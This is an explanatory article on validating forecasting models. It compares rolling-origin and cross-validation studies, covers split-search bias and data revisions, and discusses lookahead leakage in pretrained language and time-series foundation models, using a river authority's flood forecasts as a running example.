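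These falls should not be taken as typical of forecasting research. Critics examined the first civil-war paper because its results were striking, and the largest corrections come from the papers with serious errors. Kapoor and Narayanan found no such errors in the other eight papers. However, nine of the 12 reported no significance tests or measures of uncertainty when comparing models. One of the nine, a 2020 study by Blair and Sambanis, had 11 war onsets in its test data. Its best model had a ROC-AUC of 0.85, calculated from a smoothed curve, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% interval at 0.66 to 0.95. The difference between that model and the others was not statistically significant.

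## How close do rolling-origin estimates come to later performance?

A rolling-origin score is an estimate of later performance. To check it, researchers set aside the last part of a long record and treat the earlier part as all the data they have. They apply each validation method to the earlier part to estimate a model's performance, then refit the model on all of that part and score it on the later part. The difference between the estimate and the later score is the method's error. Repeating this on many data sets shows how large the errors usually are and whether a method tends to overestimate or underestimate performance.

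Even a perfect method's estimate would differ somewhat from the later score, because that score depends partly on chance, especially when the later period contains few events. Comparing the errors of different methods is more informative than the size of any one error, since all the methods are measured against the same later score.

### Tests on 62 real series

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared 11 validation methods on 62 real series, including water use, share prices and river flow. Each series had between 949 and 3,000 half-hourly, hourly or daily values, and the model forecast the next value from the previous ones. The researchers used each method to estimate the model's error from the first 70% of each series, then measured its error on the last 30%.

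Some of the methods were forms of cross-validation. The others always tested on later data:

- A single hold-out fits the model once and tests it on the final stretch.
- A repeated hold-out picks ten origins at random, fits the model to a window before each one and tests it on a shorter window after it.
- Rolling-origin validation in blocks divides the data into ten consecutive blocks and tests on each block after the first, using a model fitted to earlier blocks.

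A statistical test classified 31 of the series as stationary and 31 as changing. On the stationary series, shuffled cross-validation came closest to the later error on average, followed by the repeated hold-out. On the changing series, the single and repeated hold-outs came closest, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. The repeated hold-out did best over all 62 series. Cross-validation tended to understate the forecast error, while the forward methods tended to overstate it.

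The repeated hold-out is a rolling-origin test with random origins, but its estimates were closer to later performance than those from the versions that move forward block by block. Training size probably explains part of this difference. With ten blocks and an expanding window, the first model trains on 10% of the data and the average across models is 50%, whereas every model in the repeated hold-out trains on 60%.

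Cerqueira and colleagues also simulated three kinds of stationary series, with 1,000 series of 200 values for each. Rolling-origin validation in blocks gave the best estimates for one kind and the worst for another, and the methods differed little on the third.

All these forecasts predicted numbers one step ahead, and the outcome was known immediately. The river authority forecasts rare events and waits a year for the outcomes, so these rankings may not apply to it.

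### Tests on time-ordered tweets

Classifying dated observations is closer to event forecasting. In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) used about 1.4 million tweets in 13 language sets, which people had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. They estimated a classifier's performance on 138 stretches of tweets and compared each estimate with the classifier's score on the tweets that followed, usually the next 10,000.

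Their main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Most of the later scores were between 0.2 and 0.55. These are the median errors over the 13 language sets, where a positive error means that the estimate was too optimistic:

| Validation method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | +0.046 |
| Cross-validation in consecutive blocks, two versions | +0.009 and +0.013 |
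| Forward test, 20 origins, 90% of each window for training | −0.020 |
| Forward test, 10 origins, 90% for training | −0.023 |
| Forward test, 10 origins, two thirds for training | −0.031 |

The forward test with the smallest share of training data gave the most pessimistic estimates, as expected if the classifier improves with more data. Mozetič and colleagues found that blocked cross-validation estimated later performance significantly more accurately than shuffled cross-validation, but they found no significant difference between the best blocked and best forward methods.

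These medians don't show how much the errors varied between languages. For Albanian, shuffled cross-validation overestimated later performance by 0.206, while the forward tests overestimated it by only 0.001. For Portuguese, where the topics had changed sharply, every method underestimated later performance, and shuffled cross-validation came closest.

### Simulations in which the data change

Researchers can't control how much real series change, so *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) used simulated ones. In these series, each value depends on the previous few, and the strength of that relation changes over time. For each type of change, Schnaubelt ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 values each. In each run, he estimated a model's error on the first 80% of the values and measured it on the last 20%. He defined error as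 the share of variation that the model left unexplained.

These are the typical differences between the estimated and later errors for linear regression, calculated as square roots of the published mean squared differences. In the rolling-origin column, the model is trained on an expanding window and tested on the next block.

| How the relation changes | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Rolling origin | Last 10% only |
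|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Steady weakening, by 10% in all | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Jumps at random times | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.112 | 0.085 |
| Regular cycle | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.070 |

When nothing changed, rolling-origin validation was almost as accurate as cross-validation. When the relation weakened steadily, its typical error was about 30% smaller than that of shuffled cross-validation. After random jumps, the most recent data best reflected future conditions, so a single test on the last 10% of the data came closest to later performance. In a cycle, old conditions return, so data from the whole record become useful again.

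Schnaubelt explains this pattern with an approximation for series in which each value depends only on the one before. Leaving out a correction for change within the training period, it is

R² ≈ b² − (b − a)² − (1 − a²)/n

where R² refers to the test data, a is the strength of the relation in the training data, b is its strength in the test data, and n is the number of training observations. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5. The change in the relation lowers R² by 0.01, however long the record. Estimation error lowers it by another 0.0064 with 100 training observations, but by only 0.00006 with 10,000.

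In long records, matching the time gap between training and use during validation therefore matters more than the amount of training data, but in short records it matters less. When the relation weakened by 10%, cross-validation, especially in blocks, gave the most accurate estimates for series of fewer than about 2,000 values.

Rolling-origin estimates were also sometimes optimistic in the simulations. For linear regression, they overstated the error by 0.004 on average when nothing changed, but understated it by 0.018 when the relation was weakening. No test on past data could have shown how much weaker the relation would become. Shuffled cross-validation understated the error by 0.032 in the same series.

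For most types of change, however, the average bias was a small part of the total error. Most of the error was scatter from one series to the next, which a forecaster with a single record cannot correct.

Schnaubelt found smaller differences between validation methods when he simulated yes-or-no forecasts, but the methods still differed on real data. He used daily prices of US shares to forecast whether each share would beat that day's median return. All eight validation methods were too optimistic on average. For a random forest, shuffled cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points, blocked cross-validation by 0.41 and rolling-origin validation by 0.27. Even a gap of 0.27 points matters, because models for this task are typically right only about 54% of the time.

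A validation method that estimates performance well may not be the best one for choosing a model. A method that overestimates every model's performance by the same amount still ranks the models correctly, but one whose errors vary widely from model to model can rank the wrong one first. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) points out that earlier comparisons of validation methods had not addressed how well those methods select the best model.

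### Training size, test coverage and time order

Forward validation has to divide the record between training and testing. If the first origin is early, the first models have little to learn from. If it is late, few periods remain for testing. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, published in September 2026, expresses this conflict as an inequality:

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

Here α is the smallest share of the record that any model trains on, and β is the share used for testing. Λ is the largest share of the record that any model trains on that comes after one of that model's test dates.

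To prove this, suppose the record has T periods and the earliest tested one is period p. Then at most T − p + 1 periods are tested, and a model tested on period p without using the future can train on at most p − 1 periods. These two limits add up to T, so α + β is at most 1. Any further training data for that model must come from after period p, and Λ counts it.

Ten-fold cross-validation in consecutive blocks trains each model on 90% of the data, and the ten models together are tested on all of it, so α + β is 1.9. For the model tested on the first block, all the training data come from the future, so Λ is 0.9. The river authority's quarterly validation uses no future data. Its first model trains on 36 of the 80 quarters (0.45), and 37 quarters can serve as test origins (0.46). The other seven quarters fall in the gap or have outcomes that are still unknown.

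The inequality holds for any data and any model, but it doesn't determine how accurate an estimate will be. It also depends only on the model with the least training data. If the last half of the record is used for testing, α is 0.5 for both a single hold-out and a rolling-origin test. But the hold-out trains its only model on half the record, while a rolling-origin test with an expanding window and frequent refits trains its models on about three quarters of the record on average.

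The paper's statistical results need stronger assumptions: the data are stationary, more training data never makes the model worse, and the gaps between training and test data are long enough. Under these assumptions, forward validation is pessimistic on average. Schnaubelt's weakening relation violates the first assumption, and the rolling-origin estimate was too optimistic in that case.

When the assumptions do hold, testing on more of the record makes the estimate less variable but more pessimistic. Suppose a model fitted to the full record has a Brier score 0.005 worse than the best possible, and that this shortfall is proportional to 1/n. Suppose also that a score based on the whole record would have a standard error of 0.010. With an expanding window and frequent refits, the average pessimism is 0.005 × (−ln(1 − β)/β − 1) and the standard error is 0.010/√β:

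| Share of record tested (β) | Average pessimism | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.95 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Starting tests after about a fifth of the record works best in this example. But when events are rare, the first fifth may contain too few to fit a model.

Small training sets also affect comparisons between models. Complex models usually gain more from extra data than simple ones, so *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* warns that early origins favour simple models. This may have disadvantaged the random forest somewhat in the banking-crisis study, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to chance level.

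The paper also proves a limit on the bias from training on future data. The limit depends on how close the nearest future training observation is to the test observation, not on how much future data the model uses. A simulation with 3,000 days of random returns illustrates this. The model forecast the total return over the next 20 days by copying the outcome of the most similar day in its training data. Nothing could predict these returns, so the correlation between forecasts and outcomes should have been zero.

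| Validation method | Correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five consecutive blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Rolling origin over the last half | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Single test on the last 20% | 0.044 | 0.028 |

The first two methods use the same amount of future data, but shuffling puts that data next to nearly every test day. In a separate test, removing the two days on either side of each test day cut the false correlation from 0.34 to 0.13, and removing eight cut it to 0.02. The proven limit is hard to calculate because that requires knowing how quickly dependence fades in the process that produced the data.

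### How much the test period matters

Rare events make the choice of first origin harder. Suppose the river authority's 120 months contain 30 independent floods. If it starts testing after ten floods, it can test on 20, and a recall of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. If it waits until the model has 24 floods to learn from, only six remain for testing and the standard error rises to 0.20.

These standard errors cover only chance within one set of conditions. Performance can also differ between periods, as studies with several test periods show.

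Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, tested programs that detect malicious Android apps. They trained each detector on one year's apps and tested it on the next year's. These are the results for four detectors on one data set, measured by F1 over the 12 months of the test year:

| Detector | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
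| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have ranked MalScan first, with a score nearly double its score on 2015 or 2016. The other three detectors also did best that year, but 2018 was not simply easier. On a second data set, MalScan's score rose from 0.66 to 0.87 between the last two test years, while RAMDA's fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

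The training and test years move forward together in this design, so the results can't show whether a high score came from useful training data or an easy test year. Chow and colleagues call the effect "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits.

A small gain in one period may be nothing but chance. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*, forecast the next day's prices of bonds that holders can exchange for shares. They compared two neural networks with persistence (no change from today's price). They refit the networks before each half-year, and measured skill as the percentage reduction in squared error relative to persistence:

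| Test period | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | +0.45% | +0.48% |
| First half of 2025 | −0.35% | −0.42% |
| Second half of 2025 | −0.78% | −2.38% |
| All three | −0.35% | −1.16% |

A study that ended in 2024 could have reported that both networks beat persistence across 10,948 forecasts. But those forecasts fell on only 124 days, and bonds tend to move together on the same day. The 95% interval for the small network's skill in that period ran from −0.64% to +1.36%. The networks may never have had any skill, so the later reversal could have happened without any change in the market.

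A few cases can also dominate the result within a test period. In a single test by Zhong and colleagues covering July 2024 to December 2025, the small network did better than persistence on 50 of 90 bonds but worse overall. Among the bonds on which it did worse, five accounted for 74.4% of the extra squared error. Their prices had jumped by 25 to 50 yuan in a day, and squared error gives such jumps great weight. The rolling-origin results for banking crises also depend heavily on one worldwide crisis.

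### The case for in-sample tests

Some economists prefer to look for predictability in-sample because forward tests use so little of the data. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian made this case in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005). Researchers often find a relation that is significant in-sample but not out-of-sample, and many conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian argued that the out-of-sample test may have missed a real relation because it has less power. They also pointed out that out-of-sample tests do not automatically protect against reporting the best of many models.

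Testing on only part of a record can greatly reduce the test's power. Suppose a test on the full record has an 80% chance of detecting a real relation at the 5% significance level. If the test's precision depends only on the number of observations, that chance falls to 51% with half the record and 24% with a fifth of it. A nonsignificant out-of-sample result from a short period is therefore weak evidence that no relation exists.

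In-sample tests keep this advantage only if their critical values allow for the fitting, as Lieli and Hsu showed for ROC-AUC.

The main reply to Inoue and Kilian is that testing whether a relation exists is different from estimating how well a fitted model will forecast. A model can contain a real relation and still forecast badly, because errors in its estimated coefficients add to the forecast error. Suppose a linear model has 20 independent predictors, each with a variance of 1, and is fitted to 100 observations with a noise variance of 1. Only one predictor has a nonzero coefficient, which is 0.3. Knowing that coefficient exactly would reduce the expected squared forecast error by 0.3², or 0.09, but estimating all 20 coefficients adds at least 20/100, or 0.20. An in-sample test would usually detect the useful predictor, yet the full model would forecast worse on average than one with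 no predictors.

The two questions can therefore have different answers for the same data. The river authority can test whether soil moisture is related to floods on its whole record, using an in-sample test with the right critical values. But it needs forecasts scored on later outcomes to estimate what share of its alarms will be followed by floods, even though that estimate will be less precise.

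## When can rolling-origin validation still overstate skill?

Rolling-origin validation fits each model only to observations from before the forecast origin, but later information can still reach the forecasts. The modeller may have tried many test designs on the same historical data, or the agency that publishes the data may have corrected it since. A pretrained model may have learned from text or measurements from after the origin. Even a test without these faults cannot show how a model will perform after a change that comes later than the last origin.

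### Trying many designs on the same past

A rolling-origin test has settings, such as the first origin and the length of the training window. A modeller who tries several settings and reports the best result overstates skill, just as they would by reporting the best of many configurations. In the river authority's held-out period, for example, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.81 over the four origins of 2023 and 0.69 over the three usable origins of 2024, so someone who chose the test period after seeing these figures could report either one.

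Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how much the choice of first origin can matter. They compared a benchmark with a larger linear model that has extra, useless predictors, refitting both at every date. Their test statistic is the benchmark's total squared error minus the larger model's, divided by the variance of the noise. If the modeller reserves the first fraction ρ of a long record for fitting and adds one useless predictor, the statistic behaves like

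√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal values. The first term averages zero. The second is negative and reflects the cost of estimating a coefficient that should be zero. With a split halfway through the record it is −0.69, so the larger model usually forecasts slightly worse.

A test based on this formula is valid if the modeller fixes ρ in advance. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a modeller who tries every split between 10% and 90% of the record and keeps the most favourable one. These are the shares of worthless models that pass:

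| Intended false-positive rate | One useless predictor | Five useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

Splits that show skill by luck tend to come late in the record. Moving the split from 10% to 20% of the way through removes only a ninth of the test data, so the result changes little, but moving it from 80% to 90% removes half, so the new result depends less on the old one. Searching for the best split between 80% and 90% alone raises the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 10%. Real predictability is easier to detect with an early split, so skill that appears only in a short final test period is suspect.

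To allow for the search over splits, Hansen and Timmermann require stronger evidence from the best split. With one extra predictor, the best split's p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the predictor is useless) has to fall below 0.013 instead of 0.05. The search therefore raises the risk of a false positive about as much as running four independent tests. It covers far more than four splits, but their test periods overlap heavily, so the results are not independent.

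They applied the correction to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One predictor was the default spread, the extra interest that riskier companies pay on their bonds. It seemed to improve forecasts if the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which was not significant after the correction. The smallest p-value for the dividend yield was below 0.001, which remained significant.

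Trying several training-window lengths causes the same problem. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated records of 200 observations and tried every window from 30 to 170. Tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate had rates between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the type of test. The rate was still above 13% when only a handful of windows were tried.

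Their remedy is to use the results from all the windows and compare them with critical values that allow for the search. This can also reveal skill that a single window misses. Some economic models of monthly exchange rates beat a random walk only with short windows, so the corrected tests found more evidence of skill than a conventional test with a 120-month window. Neither study covers ROC-AUC, so the percentages do not carry over to it, but picking the best of many windows can inflate any score.

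### Backtests and later results

A backtest is a test of a trading strategy on past prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of strategies is enough to produce an impressive backtest, and notes that analysts rarely report how many they tried.

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 trading algorithms, each with at least six months of data from after it was created. It measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of returns. The backtested ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio.

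That figure alone does not prove overfitting. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even unbiased backtests would predict it poorly. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests, which is more direct evidence of overfitting.

A modeller can limit the overstatement by logging every trial, including abandoned ones, with its date, settings and score, and then correcting for the number of trials. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by that number, so at a level of 0.05, 20 trials would require a p-value below 0.0025. This is stricter than necessary when the trials are similar.

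An untouched held-out period gives a fair score even if the modeller kept no log. But a well-known period is hard to leave untouched. Anyone who builds a model of banking crises today knows what happened in 2008, and will probably choose predictors that would have worked then. Hansen and Timmermann add that researchers as a group may have tried many splits of the same record, even if each researcher tried only one.

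Registering forecasts in advance avoids this problem, because nobody can choose a method to suit outcomes that have not happened yet. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that records forecasts of continuously updated series before the outcomes occur. The register has to include every forecast, or a modeller could enter many models and later report only the winner.

### Data revised after the forecast date

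Agencies often publish a provisional figure and correct it later. Economists call the version of a data set available on a given date a vintage.

In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It revised that figure to 6.2% a month later and to 8.9% in July 2011. Suppose a model raises an alarm about unemployment whenever GDP falls at a rate of more than 5%. The model would not have raised an alarm at the end of January 2009, but a rolling-origin test run on the data published in July 2011 would record one on that date. The test uses only observations for periods before the forecast date, but their values include revisions made after it.

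Data revisions can change conclusions about a model's usefulness. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested how well the US composite leading index, an indicator meant to signal turns in the economy, predicted industrial production. The forecasts were substantially worse with the index values published at the time than with the revised ones. Statisticians had also changed the index's components over the years, partly in response to its past failures, so the revised index reflected hindsight as well as better measurements.

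Event labels can also change or arrive late. The committee that dates US recessions announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A forecaster in mid-2008 could not have trained a model on that label, but a test that uses the final list of recession dates would include it in the training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using only the predictors available at the time does not prevent leakage through labels revised later.

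The remedy is to load the vintage that was available at each origin, for both predictors and labels. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives past vintages of many US economic series. A forecaster with a private database has to save a dated copy with each forecast. The forecaster should also decide in advance which version of the outcome to score against, since a later correction can turn a false alarm into a hit.

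The river authority may revise its flow records when engineers recalibrate a gauge after a large flood. If it kept no old copies, it could start comparing provisional readings with corrected ones, then add errors of that size to the latest readings at each past origin. The drop in the score would roughly indicate how much the revisions matter.

### Pretrained models that have learned from later data

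Some forecasters use a model already trained on a very large dataset. It may be a language model, trained on text, or a time-series foundation model, which is trained on many series of measurements and can forecast a new one without further fitting. If such a model was trained on data up to 2024, moving the forecast origin back to 2015 limits the data the forecaster supplies but does not remove what the model learned about the years in between.

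Even a weak memory of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect with a simple formula. Let h be the probability the model would have given honestly, y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the weight of the remembered outcome:

forecast = (1 − w)h + wy

The squared error then falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². Suppose the honest probability h was 0.30 and the event happened (y = 1), giving a squared error of 0.49. If w is 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.65 and the squared error falls by 75%, to 0.12. In absolute terms, the reduction is largest for surprising events, where an honest forecast would have been poor.

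Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a language model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated how the forecasting questions had turned out. The average Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one such document per question, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. Scores did not improve on questions without planted outcomes. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions.

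Studies of share prices have found lookahead bias in language models that people use. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B, which was trained on data up to December 2023, whether a company's share price rose on a given date. The question included only the company and the date. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by as much as 318%, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

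They then had the model classify news headlines as good or bad for the share price, and tested whether its forecasts worked better where its recall seemed higher. When apparent recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between forecast and next-day return was about 32% stronger. For forecasts of company investment from earnings calls, the link was 12% stronger.

Another way to measure the effect is to train models only on text that predates what they forecast. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 small language models, each on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They classified 61,290 headlines twice, first using the model whose data ended the year before each headline and then using the latest model for all of them. A portfolio based on the forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 without the later data and 3.65 with it.

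Later knowledge thus added about 14% to the Sharpe ratio, and most of the measured performance remained without it. The increase was 4% for another, larger family of dated models, and a third family did not show the same consistent improvement.

### Foundation models and the rain gauges they have seen

For time-series foundation models, the evidence depends on how often the test series appeared in a model's training data. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) studied daily rainfall, a predictor the river authority might well use. They found 299 stretches of US rain-gauge records in the published training data of Chronos, a family of foundation models from Amazon. They compared Chronos's forecasts for these stretches with those for 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the training data.

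Chronos did slightly worse on gauges in its training data than on other gauges, but rainfall at the training gauges was harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers concluded that any advantage from training on a gauge was below 5.2% of the model's error measure, or 5.7% if they allowed for storms that hit several gauges. They estimated that Chronos was trained on each day of these records only about once. When they planted copies of series in the training data of several foundation models, most models needed 8 to 80 exposures before their forecasts improved detectably, and one showed no improvement after 320.

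The comparison does not capture everything Chronos may have learned about the same storms, because its training data also included neighbouring gauges and weather reconstructions for the same dates. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2025) in which adding correlated series from the test period to a small model's training data changed its errors by about 12% on average.

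Benchmarks can also include a model's training data by accident. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes one comparison in which three test data sets had already been used to train some of the models, and another that used an electricity data set on which every model had been trained.

### Disputes over how to detect later knowledge

Zhang and Stadie showed that the usual check for whether a model remembered outcomes can fail badly. The check compares the model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end, and a fall is taken as evidence that the model remembered the earlier outcomes. They tested five leading language models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the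 questions, with Brier score differences of 0.044 to 0.061.

A model can legitimately predict the months just after its cutoff better than later ones. Zhang and Stadie proved that this advantage cannot be distinguished from leakage using scores and outcomes alone, however many questions there are. They propose two checks that use outside information. One is to look for a sudden jump in the score at the cutoff, since a legitimate advantage should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have had access to the outcomes.

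Under these checks, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Five other models whose before-and-after gaps had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage. But the tests would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10, so these results do not rule out leakage in those five models.

Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with rainfall. Data from after the models' release were easier to forecast than older data, and this gap was about twice as large as the difference they wanted to measure. They also tried four detectors that assume a model predicts familiar series better. These did no better than chance at telling seen gauges from unseen ones, with ROC-AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50.

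The recall test by Gao and colleagues needs no clean comparison model, but a model may recall more about dates with important news, and headlines on those dates may predict returns better for reasons unrelated to recall. Gao and colleagues answer that the link between recall and accuracy disappears after the training cutoff. That supports their explanation, but apparent recall is almost zero after the cutoff, so it varies little and a link would be hard to detect.

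Detection methods are still too unreliable to confirm that a model was not trained on the test data. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, treats automatic detection of this overlap as an unsolved problem. It relies on a declaration of which tasks overlap with a model's training data, and replaces the model's scores on those tasks with an older model's.

### Testing a pretrained model without later knowledge

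The safest test on past data uses only outcomes from after the model's training cutoff, but this can leave very little data. If the river authority used a foundation model trained on data up to December 2023, only five of the 37 origins, 2023Q4 to 2024Q4, would have outcomes entirely after the cutoff.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used this approach in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* to compare 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained. They set the origin at 1 January 2026, after every model had been released. Pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups of series, those covering web traffic, weather and air quality. An older statistical method ranked first for electricity, and no method was detectably better than the others for exchange rates.

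The largest gain was for weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the winning model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Earlier Wikipedia traffic made up most of that model's training data. The gain reflects real skill at forecasting Wikipedia traffic, but someone forecasting another kind of series should not expect the same gain, even though none of the test outcomes were in the training data.

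Models trained on dated text, such as those of Yan and colleagues, can be tested at much earlier origins. But they are expensive to train and usually small, so their scores do not describe the larger model a forecaster may want to use. Removing company names and dates from the prompt is cheaper, but Gao and colleagues warn that it leaves subtler traces of memory.

If the model can search the web, its search results need the same care. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that search engines can return pages that reveal the answer despite a date limit. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Someone who writes questions about 2025 from later news reports will write few about companies that closed in 2024, so a model can infer from a question about a company that it survived.

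Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids all of these problems, at the cost of waiting for the outcomes.

### Change after the last origin

If the river authority opens a new dam in 2026, the earlier origins provide no evidence of how the model will perform once the dam is operating. Rolling-origin validation can show how well the procedure performed through past changes, but the next change may be of a different kind.

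Some models lose accuracy slowly after they are fitted. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, studied models that forecast which American pupils will graduate from high school. They fitted the models to 70% of the pupils who were in ninth grade (aged about 14) in 2006 and tested them on the other 30%. They then refit the models on all the 2006 pupils and scored them on every later group up to 2020 without refitting again.

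| Model | ROC-AUC, 2006 pupils left out of fitting | ROC-AUC, 2020 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The scores in between varied, mostly from 0.80 to 0.87. The tree-based models held up better than logistic regression here, but this was not always so. When the researchers fitted the models to three years of pupils instead of one, logistic regression had the highest minimum score of the three models. They also cite a study of pupils who cheat an online tutoring system, in which the performance of simple decision trees declined less over time than that of XGBoost.

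These averages combine districts where the models performed differently. In three of the four school districts that Esbenshade and colleagues examined separately, the three models began with ROC-AUCs between 0.8 and 0.9. In the fourth, performance fell rapidly, even during the years used for training. The national data came from a changing set of districts, between 16 and 62 in any year, so the trend partly reflects which districts were included.

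Even a model with a stable ROC-AUC can lose precision if the base rate falls. If the river authority's model kept its held-out recall and false-positive rate but floods dropped from 9% to 4% of outcomes, its precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.29.

### Scoring live forecasts

The only direct test of a refit model is to score its forecasts of outcomes that nobody knew when it was fitted. The authority saves the model and its threshold, records every forecast before the period begins, and later compares them all with the outcomes. It should also save the data it used, so that later revisions to the data cannot change the forecasts.

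The authority refits its model every quarter, so a year of live forecasts comes from four models, and their combined score measures the refitting procedure rather than any one model. To test the model it refit at the end of 2025, the authority has to keep an unchanged copy and continue forecasting with it alongside the later models. Comparing the two sets of forecasts on the same dates also shows whether refitting helps.

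Such a test would last until autumn 2027, when the last outcomes for the four origins from 2025Q4 to 2026Q3 will be known. If the frozen model raises four alarms a quarter, as in the held-out period, it will raise 16 at those origins. If its true precision were still 0.50 and the alarms were independent, the chance of four or fewer hits would be about 4%, so a result that low would be a reason to suspect that the model had become worse. But one storm can decide several alarms at once, so the real chance would be higher than 4% and the evidence weaker.

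The authority can watch for trouble before outcomes are known by checking whether the predictors or the number of alarms have changed. A jump from four alarms a quarter to 12 needs an explanation. It may mean that the model has failed or that the risk of floods has increased, and only the outcomes can show which.

Live scores can also mislead if people act on the forecasts. If the authority lowers a reservoir after an alarm and this prevents a flood, the useful warning is scored as a false alarm. Xu and colleagues note that published forecasts can also influence outcomes in financial markets. The authority should log what it did after each alarm and report separately the cases where its action could have changed the outcome.
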